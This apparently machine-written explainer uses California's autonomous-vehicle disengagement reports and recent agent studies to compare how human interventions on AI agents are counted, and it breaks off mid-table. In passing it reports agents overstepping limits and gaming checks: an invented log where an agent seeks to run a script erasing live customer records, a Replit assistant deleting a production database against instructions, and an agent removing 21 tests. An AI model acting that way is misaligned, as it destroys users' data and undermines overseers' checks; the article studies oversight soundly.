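# Human intervention rates as a measure of AI agent reliability

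## What an intervention rate is and how one gets recorded

A human intervention rate is the number of times a person steps in while an AI agent works, divided by the amount of work the agent does. If a person corrects an agent six times in three hours, the rate is two interventions per hour. The idea comes from road tests of self-driving cars. From 2014 until April 2026, California required companies running these tests to report how often their cars switched from automated to human driving. Researchers and AI companies now compute similar figures for agents that write software or plan laboratory work, but they treat the figures as evidence of quite different things.

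### Agents and their supervisors

The word "agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading AI companies stress different properties when they explain it. A workable definition is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or operating a website, to reach a goal. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only answers, an agent can also change a file or send an email. Each time an agent uses a tool, it makes a *tool call*.

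Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a login page. The agent searches the project for the relevant files, changes some lines, runs the tests, reads the results and tries again if a test fails. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The work may take seconds or most of an hour, and the developer can interrupt at any point.

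A *turn* is one stretch of such work, from a person's message until the agent finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models, measures turns this way and puts their median length in Claude Code at around 45 seconds. A *session* is a series of turns in one conversation or job. Usage varies, even within Anthropic, whose documentation for programmers who build their own agents defines a turn as a single round trip of tool calls and results. One complicated request can then run through many turns, so a rate per turn would be far lower for the same work.

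The *supervisor* is the person who watches, approves or can stop the agent's work. The role is older than language models. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Thomas Sheridan's account of how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Many programmers who use coding agents are now supervisors too. In a survey of 203 such developers, 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

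### Events divided by exposure

An *intervention* is an event in which a person changes, stops or takes over what an agent is doing. *Exposure* is the amount of work over which someone counts those events. The rate is then

intervention rate = number of interventions ÷ exposure

and the *time between interventions* is the same fraction turned over, with exposure in hours:

time between interventions = hours of agent work ÷ number of interventions

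A rate of two interventions per hour can also be reported as an average of thirty minutes between interventions. If there are no interventions, the average time between them has no finite value.

Intervention rates can also be measured against units other than hours. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agent design and evaluation, gives one formula that averages interventions over tasks and another that divides them by the steps the agent took. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for chemistry, proposes dividing the number of points where a human must sign off by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. Anthropic reports interventions per session for its own staff, who averaged 5.4 in August 2025 and 3.3 in December.

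### From a fault to a logged event

An event enters the numerator only after several steps. The agent takes an action, which may or may not be a fault. The supervisor has to notice a problem, decide it is worth acting on, and step in. Software or a person then records the event and categorizes it. A change in how supervisors respond or how events are recorded can change the rate, even if the agent behaves exactly as before.

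Many interventions happen even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In the largest group, 32%, the person supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. But in 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone, in 7% the person wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the person had changed the requirements. These last three reasons, which are not complaints about the agent's work, account for nearly a fifth of interruptions. A team that often changes its requirements will therefore interrupt a good agent more than a team that rarely does.

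The opposite case, a fault with no intervention, depends first on whether the supervisor notices. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this directly. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to do the work. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a planted defect that still passed the automatic checks, so only a closer look could expose it. Participants knew that the checks covered basic functions only. The 71 usable cases thinned out like this:

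| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Agent delivered code with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Participant did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Participant checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Participant then fixed the defect | 26 |

Two more people fixed the defect in other ways, bringing the total to 28 repairs for 71 faults. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant who missed the defect still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

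The experiment had two rounds, with one hidden defect per person in each, and participants saw their first results before they began the second. Repairs rose from 10 of 36 cases to 18 of 35 because people got better at finding the defects. They did not check more often (about 91% did some extra checking in both rounds), but their checks hit the right spot more often and they understood the results better. Someone using a log of those repairs to measure the agent would wrongly conclude that it had become nearly twice as bad. These were small exercises with planted errors, and the share of repairs ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figure of 39% is a poor guide to ordinary work. The gap between faults and corrections is a more reliable finding, because the experimenters knew exactly how many faults there were.

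A supervisor who notices a problem may still choose not to intervene. In interviews before the experiment, people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they accepted weaker output when they were in a hurry or when the result mattered little. Others intervene in ways that a log may not record. Park and colleagues, who watched 19 experienced developers at work, list "Teach" and "Manual Fix" as separate stages of supervision. A developer who sends the agent a correction leaves a message in the session, but one who repairs the line by hand in an ordinary editor may leave no record there, even though the agent made the same mistake.

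An intervention has to be logged before it can be counted, but only 41 of the 203 developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents do. Claude Code can export detailed records once someone sets this up. According to Anthropic's documentation, each user message then opens a record, with the tool calls nested under it and a separate timing for how long each call waited for a permission decision. The record of each decision includes "accept" or "reject" and the source, which may be a settings file, an automatic script or one of several kinds of user choice. An analyst who counts every "reject" without checking the source will therefore count some automatic refusals as human interventions.

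An intervention rate can change by a factor of about ten depending on what counts as an intervention. In the Claude Code sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) collected from real users, people interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. After roughly 46% of prompts, they pushed back with a correction once the agent had stopped.

### Reliability, autonomy and safety

People use the rate as a proxy for an agent's *reliability* (whether its work comes out right), *autonomy* (how much latitude it has) and *safety* (how much harm results). An invented log of one coding session shows how far these three can diverge. The right-hand column contains what an all-knowing observer would add.

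| Time | Entry in the log | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | Supervisor asks for a page that exports invoices as a spreadsheet | |
| 9:06 | Agent requests permission to install a package; supervisor allows it | Routine |
| 9:15 | Agent stops to ask whether unpaid invoices belong in the file | The request left this open |
| 9:17 | Supervisor answers; work resumes | |
| 9:24 | Agent requests permission to run a cleanup script; supervisor refuses | The script would have erased live customer records |
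| 9:38 | Agent stops and reports that the page is ready | The file omits invoices from the last day of each month, and nobody notices |
| 9:41 | Supervisor tells the agent to put the columns in the order requested | A trivial fault |
| 9:49 | Supervisor interrupts to ask for another date format; work resumes at 9:50 | She changed her mind |
| 10:08 | Agent stops; supervisor accepts the work | The missing invoices are still missing |

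The agent worked for 60 minutes over four turns. If the refusal, the correction and the interruption count as interventions, the rate is three per hour, or one every twenty minutes on average.

The rate of three interventions per hour matches the agent's three faults only by coincidence. Two of the interventions were responses to faults, the cleanup script and the column order. The third was a change of mind, and the third fault remained in the finished work. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its function without failure, for a given period and under given conditions, and one of their standard measures is the mean time between failures. Time between interventions looks similar, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that the classical definition does not yet carry over to agents, partly because there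 is no settled definition of failure: an agent can reach a correct result by unsafe steps, or deliver something that looks acceptable but breaks an unstated rule. An intervention rate avoids this difficulty by counting the supervisor's reactions instead of failures. That makes it easy to compute, but it also means that a number meant to describe the agent partly reflects the supervisor's behavior.

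For autonomy, the faults hardly matter. The relevant facts are that the supervisor had to deal with the agent five times in an hour, counting the permission she gave and the question she answered, and that it never worked for more than 18 minutes without her. Much of that follows from her settings. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and they grade it by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests how personal the choice is. Developers rated the autonomy they grant across 11 kinds of work, and differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, against 2.1% for differences between the kinds of work. (The other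 70% fell under neither heading.)

The entry at 9:24 matters most for safety. If the supervisor had switched on automatic approval that morning, the script would have run and deleted the customer records. Unless she spotted the damage in time, the log would then show two interventions in the hour instead of three, and the time between interventions would have improved from twenty minutes to thirty. A plain count gives the refusal that saved the database the same weight as the complaint about column order. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about accuracy scores with two imaginary file-management agents. Both are right 80% of the time, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

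Published definitions disagree about which property of an agent the intervention count measures. *AI Agent Systems* lists the human intervention rate under safety, alongside the rate of policy violations, and includes manual approvals, corrections and rollbacks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts the human approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes and treats the total as a measure of autonomy. Fewer approvals are good under the autonomy definition, provided that the agent keeps to its security policy, but under the safety definition a fall in approvals could mean either safer work or just less supervision.

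### Why count interventions when benchmarks exist

AI developers already have benchmarks, which measure the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent solves, typically in one run in an unchanging environment. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and reliability improved only slightly over that period while accuracy rose a good deal. The researchers also cite an incident in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

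An intervention rate comes from actual work, with the user's own vague requests and untidy files. It also reflects the user's effect on how the agent works, which a test without people leaves out. Anthropic argues that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how independently an agent works, so no test before release can fully characterize that independence.

The rate is also useful because it measures how much human attention an agent needs, which is still a lot. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Unlike a benchmark score, the intervention rate helps estimate how many agents one person can supervise. Someone could supervise many agents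 if each needed one intervention a day, but a few at most if each needed one every twenty minutes.

Interventions are only the part of a person's oversight that is recorded while the agent works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that oversight begins as early as configuration and planning. A developer who spends an hour writing careful instructions and then lets the agent finish undisturbed has an intervention rate of zero.

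## California's disengagement reports and why the state dropped them

The California legislature voted in 2012 to let companies test self-driving cars on public roads, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote the rules for those tests in 2014. One rule required companies to file yearly disengagement reports with the number of switches to human driving and the miles covered. Journalists and the companies soon used these reports to calculate intervention rates.

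The state repealed the rule on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) states that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department had proposed collecting more of them a year earlier.

### What companies had to report

Every company with a permit to test autonomous cars on public roads had to report disengagements. At first, this covered only cars with a trained driver behind the wheel. In April 2018 the state began to allow tests with nobody in the driver's seat, according to a briefing for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The rule also applied to those cars.

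*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode that happened because the technology detected a failure or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car without a driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. A driver taking the wheel because her shift was over did not count as a disengagement.

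Companies recorded each disengagement and submitted a summary by January 1 for the twelve months through November 30. For each disengagement, they reported the type of road, whether a driver was aboard, whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it, and what caused it, in language a non-technical reader could understand. They also listed the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

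A company's first report covered the period from the day it received its permit to November 30 of the following year. Startups such as Zoox, which began testing in 2016, did not have to report until early 2018, so the 2016 figures omit their earliest miles, when their cars presumably performed worst.

The rule exempted a great deal of driving. According to the California DMV's press release about the last reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), it excluded driving on private roads, in other states, and in simulation, as well as any system below Level 3. On the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, Level 3 is the lowest level at which the car itself does all the driving. Cars operating under a *deployment* permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers, were also exempt.

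That last exemption came to matter most, because it removed a company's paid trips from the reports once its cars were good enough to earn fares. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in the final reporting period, December 2024 to November 2025, nearly half of them with no driver. The California State Assembly counted 61.5 million miles driven by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, between 2023 and September 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

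### What the figures looked like

The reports for 2016 show both the appeal of the numbers and the trouble with them. Harris (2017), in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, added up 2,578 disengagements at nine companies and worked out that a self-driving car in California had failed about every three hours. Three of the nine companies looked like this:

| Company | Miles in 2016 | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
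|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 0.2 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 331 |
| Bosch | 983 | over 1,400 | 1,467 |

Bosch's three cars accounted for more than half of the state's disengagements but only about 0.15% of its miles. Waymo's cars drove more than 7,000 times as far per disengagement as Bosch's. Harris warns against concluding that Waymo's cars were that much better, because each company counted disengagements in its own way.

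The companies also used their permits for different purposes. Waymo and Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, ran large general test programs. Bryant Walker-Smith of the University of South Carolina suggested to Harris that engineers at other companies were probably taking a local car out now and then to collect data for a particular project. Nearly all of Tesla's disengagements came from four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly while the company was filming a promotional video. Tesla had reported none for 2015.

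Pooling all the companies' reports for 2016 gives a statewide rate of about 4 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which doesn't describe any one company's cars. It is twenty times Waymo's rate and less than a three-hundredth of Bosch's.

A single company's figures over several years are more informative. Waymo's rate fell from 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016, 0.18 in 2017 and 0.09 in 2018. Waymo (2019) announced the last figure as one disengagement per 11,017 miles. The number of disengagements rose from roughly 63 in 2017 to roughly 109 in 2018, but the rate halved because the company drove more than three times as far (1.2 million miles, up from 352,000).

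Even a single company's trend can mislead when mileage is low. Cruise's rate fell from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016, but its cars drove less than 5 miles in that first month, so the starting rate is based on only a handful of disengagements.

### Who decided that a takeover was necessary

Under the second half of the definition, a takeover counted if safety required it, and the company itself made that judgment.

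This left companies a lot of discretion. According to Harris, Waymo acknowledged that its drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year, and it left most of those takeovers out of its report. It used simulation to decide which ones to include. Engineers took the car's recording of the scene up to the moment the driver stepped in, then ran the driving software from that point to see what the car would have done. Waymo reported the takeover only if the car would have done something unsafe.

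Waymo's test drivers took over many thousands of times in 2016. The company reported 124 of these takeovers as disengagements, and calculated that in nine of them the car would otherwise have hit an obstacle or another road user. The year before, it had counted 13 such cases in about two thirds as many miles. The rate for 2016 depends on which events are counted. There was one hypothetical collision about every 70,000 miles and one reported disengagement every 5,100 miles, while takeovers were far more frequent. If "many thousands" meant 5,000, Waymo's rate with every takeover included would have been about 8 per 1,000 miles, forty times the published rate.

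Replaying a disengagement in simulation is a sensible way to find out whether it was needed. A good test driver steps in early, before anyone can know whether the car would have braked for a cyclist, so a record of the disengagement alone does not distinguish a rescue from a *needless intervention*, meaning one on work that would have come out right without it.

But the engineers also have to simulate everyone else on the road. A cyclist would have reacted to a car that kept going, and the longer the simulation runs, the more its result depends on how well the engineers have modeled cyclists. The company whose rate depended on the result also owned the simulator. And replaying takeovers cannot reveal a *missed fault*, where the driver should have taken over but didn't.

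Walker-Smith also asked whether Waymo's cars could have pulled off to the side of the road in the reported cases where the car itself initiated the handover. For a car that will one day have no driver, this matters more than the number of handovers, but the disengagement rate doesn't measure it.

### The objections and the reply

By February 2020, developers were complaining that the reports were neither a relevant nor an accurate measure of technical progress, according to FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), a summary of a Reuters story.

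The objection that eventually persuaded the DMV was that the most cautious test program can end up with the worst disengagement figure. A driver who takes over early because a school is letting out may add one to the count, just as a software failure at speed does.

The count also gives no extra weight to the most important events. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a street sign. Its driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the car struck the sign. Federal investigators found that a diagnostic check could flag a harmless rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location, and this had switched the system off. Under the rule, this counted as one disengagement, the same as a false alarm on an empty road.

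Testing on easy roads also makes a company's rate look better. Companies gave the type of road for each disengagement but reported their miles only by car and by month, so outsiders could not correct for this by calculating separate rates for city streets and freeways. Waymo wrote that it deliberately looked for difficult places to test, and that disengagements in new territory were good because each one exposed something to fix. This is surely the right way to test, but it makes a company's rate look worse.

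A company could also lower its disengagement rate by encouraging drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. This would have been the easiest way to improve the rate, but it would have made the tests more dangerous. The filings can't show whether any company did this, because companies reported takeovers but not the moments when a driver hesitated.

The defense against these criticisms is that hardly any other data was public. Arizona and Pennsylvania, where Uber was testing in early 2017, required no reports of disengagements or failures. California also collected crash reports from companies with test permits, but crashes are rare (none of the 2,578 disengagements in 2016 led to one), so a fleet has to drive a very long way before a low crash count is strong evidence of safety. Despite his warnings, Harris thought the disengagement reports gave a unique glimpse of how much each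 company was testing, where, and what was going wrong.

That seems a fair assessment of the reports. The causes and monthly mileage were useful to outsiders, but the headline rate was no basis for ranking companies. The California DMV itself said the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### From more reporting to repeal

In April 2025 the department still planned to improve the reports. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) proposed collecting them every month, with standard categories in place of each company's own. Companies could no longer have used simulation to filter out takeovers, because they would have had to report even those they later concluded were unnecessary. The only exemptions would have been for planned tests and for cars that had reached the edge of their operating area. The department said that it used the reports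 to discuss problems and fixes with manufacturers, and that they would also be used in applications for driverless testing.

The industry was united against the expansion. Companies argued that disengagements had less to do with safety than system failures or immobilized vehicles did, because test drivers often take over for discretionary or routine reasons. Commenters also complained about the work of reporting events that had no bearing on safety. The California DMV agreed with them in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which it published for comment in December 2025, and the repeal followed in April.

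In its stated grounds for ending the reports, the California DMV cites comments from the industry but no analysis of the reports themselves, despite more than a decade of filings. It also describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text was narrower. The department's abandoned 2025 draft came close to that description, since it would have counted any takeover the driver judged appropriate.

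Some companies may well have reported routine takeovers anyway, since companies interpreted the definition differently. If so, the definition was too loose, and the department could have tightened it instead of dropping the reports.

### What companies file now

The new duties depend on the permit, as the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out:

| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
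|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers after a system failure | Monthly | – | Quarterly (Level 3 cars) |
| Immobilized vehicles | – | Monthly | Quarterly (Levels 4 and 5) |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | – |
| Miles traveled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Crashes | Within days, then updates | Within days, then updates | Within days, then updates |

Crash reporting began immediately, on April 28, 2026. The other requirements took effect 120 days later, so monthly reporting began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. The last disengagement reports cover the period up to November 30, 2025, and the next set would have been due in January 2027. The repeal therefore seems to leave several months for which companies don't have to give the state either the old figures or the new ones.

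*Takeovers after a system failure* are the closest successors to disengagements. The full term for such a failure is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", which means a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the automation from reliably doing its share of the driving. A company reports the time, coordinates and cause each time a test driver takes over because of such a failure. In a Level 3 car on sale to the public, the owner or whoever else is at the wheel takes over.

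*Immobilizations* are the equivalent for cars with nobody at the wheel. The California State Assembly defines an immobilization as a stop in an active traffic lane where the car cannot continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, on the spot or by remote control. Until now, the DMV learned of such stops only through social media and the news. Companies must report how many minutes the car was stopped, what they tried before a person drove it, and whether it was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. Stops that a remote assistant resolves with advice do not count, and the California DMV says many stops end that way.

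*Hard braking* has exact thresholds. A company reports an event if, in autonomous mode,

- the car loses at least 3 meters per second of speed (about 6.7 miles per hour),
- it brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second, and
- the road has a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher.

Braking at 5 meters per second squared for half a second reduces speed by only 2.5 meters per second, so a car that barely meets the second condition fails the first. To meet both, it has to brake a little harder or longer. The April 2025 draft applied to all public roads. The California DMV added the speed-limit condition because sudden braking is more likely to cause a collision on faster roads, and because it did not want harmless, even prudent, braking to mislead the public. As a result, the count leaves out every city street with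 a lower limit.

Companies send the state the same crash reports they must file with the federal road safety agency, and they must keep doing so even if the federal government drops its requirement. Since July 1, 2026, police officers can also issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent.

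### What the change keeps and discards

The new system keeps a narrower form of disengagement reporting, in which companies log when a person takes over and the DMV can divide the count by miles. It is broader than the old system in one respect, since commercial fleets must now report their miles, immobilizations and crashes. System failures also remain part of the permit process, and a company that wants to widen the conditions under which it tests driverless cars must submit a year's worth of them.

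Unlike disengagements, hard braking and crashes can happen without anyone intervening. A nervous driver and a relaxed one will therefore usually produce the same record, although a driver who takes over early enough can still prevent the car from braking hard.

The state no longer counts a takeover just because the driver judged that the car was about to do something unsafe. For example, a test car with every sensor and program in working order might begin to turn across a cyclist's path, forcing the driver to grab the wheel. The old rule counted this as a disengagement because safety required the takeover. Now it counts only if the misjudgment qualifies as a malfunction, and the company decides whether it does. It might qualify, since the definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

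Companies still have discretion over what they report, but they now judge whether something malfunctioned rather than whether a takeover was necessary. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the new rules, limits that discretion by requiring companies to report every such system failure, regardless of what their simulations predict would have happened.

A test based on malfunction would suit AI agents poorly. When a coding agent leaves a day's invoices out of a file or tries to delete live customer records, the software has usually made a bad decision without malfunctioning. California no longer clearly counts interventions that stop working software from acting on a bad decision.

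## What counts as an intervention on an AI agent

Interventions on an AI agent are harder to count than takeovers of a self-driving car because they come in so many forms. Someone can answer a question, click "no" or quietly fix a file by hand, and may not think of any of it as an intervention. When a test driver grabs the steering wheel, the car can record a single event. Even so, companies in California counted takeovers in different ways for years, and the state now asks only about those that follow a system failure.

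### Seven kinds of help

This table sorts the main candidates, with an invented example of each.

| What the person does | Example | Who starts it | Is the agent at fault? | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a turn | Halts an agent that keeps reloading the same page | The person | Often, though she may have changed her mind | Seconds, plus the time spent watching |
| Corrects the work afterwards | Points out that the hotel has no parking, which she had asked for | The person | Usually | A message, plus the time spent checking |
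| Refuses an approval prompt | Turns down a request to overwrite last year's accounts | The agent or its permission settings | Sometimes | Seconds, or minutes if she reads what she is refusing |
| Answers a question | Explains which of two clients called Smith she meant | The agent | Rarely | A minute or so, plus the interruption |
| Edits the output | Rewrites a wrong paragraph herself | The person | Usually | Anything up to hours |
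| Restarts a crashed run | Relaunches the agent after the network drops | Nobody (the software fails) | Rarely | Seconds, once she notices |
| Changes the goal | Asks for slides instead of a report | The person | No | A message, plus any wasted work |

Readers of a log can usually tell who started an event, but who starts it depends heavily on how the agent was designed. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a team of AI agents that translates C programs into Rust. A managing agent calls a person once the others have gone a set number of rounds without progress, typically five to ten. If the designers raised that limit, the person would probably get fewer calls, although the agents would be no better at translating.

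In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants each used a browser agent for 20 tasks, such as checking the trade-in value of a video game. They could take control whenever they liked.

Fault is much harder to settle. From the participants' notes and comments, Guo and colleagues drew three kinds of reason for stepping in:

- *Errors.* The agent clicked the wrong thing, acted too early or got stuck in a loop.
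- *Unmet preferences.* The agent ignored a limit in the request, such as shoes "under $100", or the user realized only while watching that she cared which brand of toothpaste it bought.
- *Difficult pages.* The agent couldn't cope with a dropdown menu or a captcha, or part of the page failed to load.

These groups don't separate interventions by whether the agent was at fault. Unmet preferences include ignoring a $100 limit, which is clearly a mistake, and failing to guess a brand of toothpaste, which nobody can blame an agent for. A captcha exists to keep software out, so an agent that needs a person to solve one is arguably working as it should. Some participants also took over before anything had gone wrong, particularly on tasks they were repeating because of earlier errors. Nobody can tell from a log whether the agent would have failed again, which is the problem Waymo tried to solve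 with simulation.

The browser agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current agents probably handle dropdown menus better, but they still can't act on a preference the user hasn't formed yet.

The person's effort is easier to measure, at least for the intervention itself. On the ten tasks that every participant did, people spent an average of 24 seconds acting and the agent spent 93. But participants also had to keep watching during those 93 seconds in case they needed to step in.

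### Where researchers draw the line

Guo and colleagues count changes of control. An intervention in their data is one unbroken stretch of steps by the person, however long, and they calculate two separate figures for each user:

frequency = stretches of human control ÷ all steps

intensity = human steps ÷ agent steps

Suppose the agent and the person each take ten steps on a website. The frequency is 1/20 if the person takes all ten in a row and 10/20 if the two alternate. The intensity is 1 in both cases, because the person took as many steps as the agent. Neither measure counts a person pausing the agent, looking around and letting it continue. Participants also had up to three tries at each task and chose one to submit, so any help they gave in the other tries is missing from the data.

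Most people steer a coding agent by sending it messages, which calls for a different rule. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, replay recorded coding sessions with new agents while a language model plays the user. For a study in which people replayed their own sessions, they needed to find the moments when the person had objected to something. They gave a language model coding rules with four kinds of *pushback*:

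- *Corrected:* the agent got something wrong or misunderstood, and the person wants it fixed.
- *Rejected:* the person declines or undoes what the agent did or proposed, which includes refusing a tool call.
- *Interrupted:* the person cuts a turn short.
- *Redirected:* the agent's actions lead the person to try another approach or give it different work.

Everything else gets the label "none", including answering the agent's question, supplying information it could not have had, asking for an explanation, and assigning the next task after it finishes the last one. A question can be pushback, however, if it casts doubt on the agent's choice. These rules group interruptions and later corrections together, whereas *SWE-chat* counted them separately and found rates that differed about tenfold.

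Kim and colleagues also score agents on the burden they place on users, and for that purpose they count every message after the opening request:

adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

If an agent meets 80% of the goals, but the simulated user sends seven messages where the real one sent five, the score is 80 × 6/8 = 60. Answering the agent's question therefore adds to the user's burden even though it isn't pushback. It makes sense to count burden and pushback separately, because people also spend time on messages that contain no complaint.

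Wang and colleagues leave out events that were too small. They used Reboot to translate six programs, and one of the researchers answered its calls for help. They report 29 interventions of roughly five minutes each:

| Purpose of the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Clarify the task | 10 |
| Clarify the workflow | 7 |
| Correct a misbehaving agent | 6 |
| Make a design decision | 3 |
| Restart an agent after a timeout or similar | 3 |

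One of the misbehaving agents had removed 21 tests that it should have synchronized. Wang and colleagues exclude four other events, such as restarting a hung agent, on the grounds that these took seconds and that sturdier software would make them unnecessary. It isn't obvious why some restarts count and others don't. Excluding these events barely affects the total, but it matters for a single program. The translation of awk, a text-processing language, needed one intervention by the published count and three with the excluded events added.

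The argument about sturdier software would also exclude most of the interventions the researchers did count, since they say better instructions could in principle have prevented those.

Fei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MatHarness*, turn that thought into a formula. Their agent spent several weeks on a problem in chemistry, namely how the molecules in a reaction move zinc atoms toward or away from the surface of a copper catalyst. It made 13,679 tool calls and received 16 human interventions, which the researchers divide into two parts:

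total interventions = one-time fixes + help needed on every run

Four of the 16 interventions were one-time fixes (three technical corrections and one constraint on method). The team wrote each into reusable instructions, and none of the problems came back. The other twelve were the opening statement of the problem, two changes of goal and nine approvals at decision points. Fei and colleagues argue that the human effort spent on the fixes will shrink toward zero over later projects, so only the other twelve measure the agent's continuing need for people.

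The split is useful, but it is based on a single project. A fix that held for a few weeks may not carry over to the next project, which may need fixes of its own. One-time fixes can also be important. One of these four restricted which running programs the agent could kill on shared machines, and anyone interested in safety would want to count it.

It can be unclear whether the agent or a human made a fix. According to the main text of *MatHarness*, the system itself traced a stalled calculation to a damaged file and restarted it, but the appendix lists the same repair among the human corrections.

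Some interventions matter far more than their share of the count. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) lists every human intervention on an agent that spent about ten weeks improving the design of an image-recognition model. There were nine for roughly a hundred experiments, beginning with the research brief and ending with the decision to stop. In between, the researchers gave the agent access to scientific literature, moved it to harder problems and, when progress stalled, told it to try structural changes instead of adjusting settings.

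Safdar and Saadeldin call all nine interventions strategic because the agent always chose the next experiment and wrote the code itself. But one intervention included a list of five example directions, and the agent's experiments in the last phase eventually included versions of all five. The researchers acknowledge that the list shaped the agent's direction. That intervention still counts as one, the same as their instruction to stop checking the job queue.

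The difference between the totals of 16 and nine has as much to do with how each project was designed as with how well either agent worked, so it doesn't show that one agent needed more help than the other. More than half of the interventions in *MatHarness* were approvals at decision points, whereas Safdar and Saadeldin let their agent make its own decisions between phases. Both totals include the opening brief, which the count for Reboot leaves out.

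### One session, three counts

Suppose a librarian has an agent move her catalog into new software. The agent works for two hours in total, and she interacts with it nine times. The third column applies the rules of Kim and colleagues, and the last shows whether the agent was at fault.

| What happens | Her time | Pushback? | Agent's fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks whether to keep records of lost books; she says yes | 2 min | No | No |
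| The agent requests permission to install a conversion program; she allows it | 1 min | No | No |
| She tells the agent to convert records in batches instead of one by one (either would have worked) | 3 min | Yes | No |
| The agent requests permission to merge duplicate entries; she refuses, mistaking them for separate editions | 5 min | Yes | No |
| She halts the agent, which keeps rereading one file | 4 min | Yes | Yes |
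| The network drops and she restarts the run | 1 min | No | No |
| The agent reports that it has finished; she points out garbled accents in authors' names | 3 min | Yes | Yes |
| She corrects publishers' names by hand, because the agent misspelled them | 15 min | No | Yes |
| She asks the agent to add the library's DVDs | 2 min | No | No |
| **Total: 9 events** | **36 min** | **4** | **3** |

If every event counts, the librarian intervened once every 13 minutes of agent work. Counting only pushback gives one intervention every 30 minutes, and counting only faults gives one every 40. Under the web study's definition, she would have intervened only once in two hours, when she corrected the spelling, since that was the only time she did the agent's work herself.

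The narrower counts also include different events. Her refusal to merge the duplicates counts as pushback, although the intervention was needless. The spelling corrections responded to a real fault and took 15 of her 36 minutes, but they don't count as pushback because she never sent a message about them. A team that switched definitions would change both its headline rate and which faults it learned about.

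### When another AI steps in

The 29 human interventions on Reboot are what remained after another agent had dealt with most of the calls for help. The system raised 125 requests during the six translations. A "user delegator", an agent that stands in for the user, answered 96 of them and passed the other 29 to a person. The translations ran for 291 hours in total, so the time between events depends a great deal on which ones count:

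| Events counted | Number | Running time per event |
|---|---|---|
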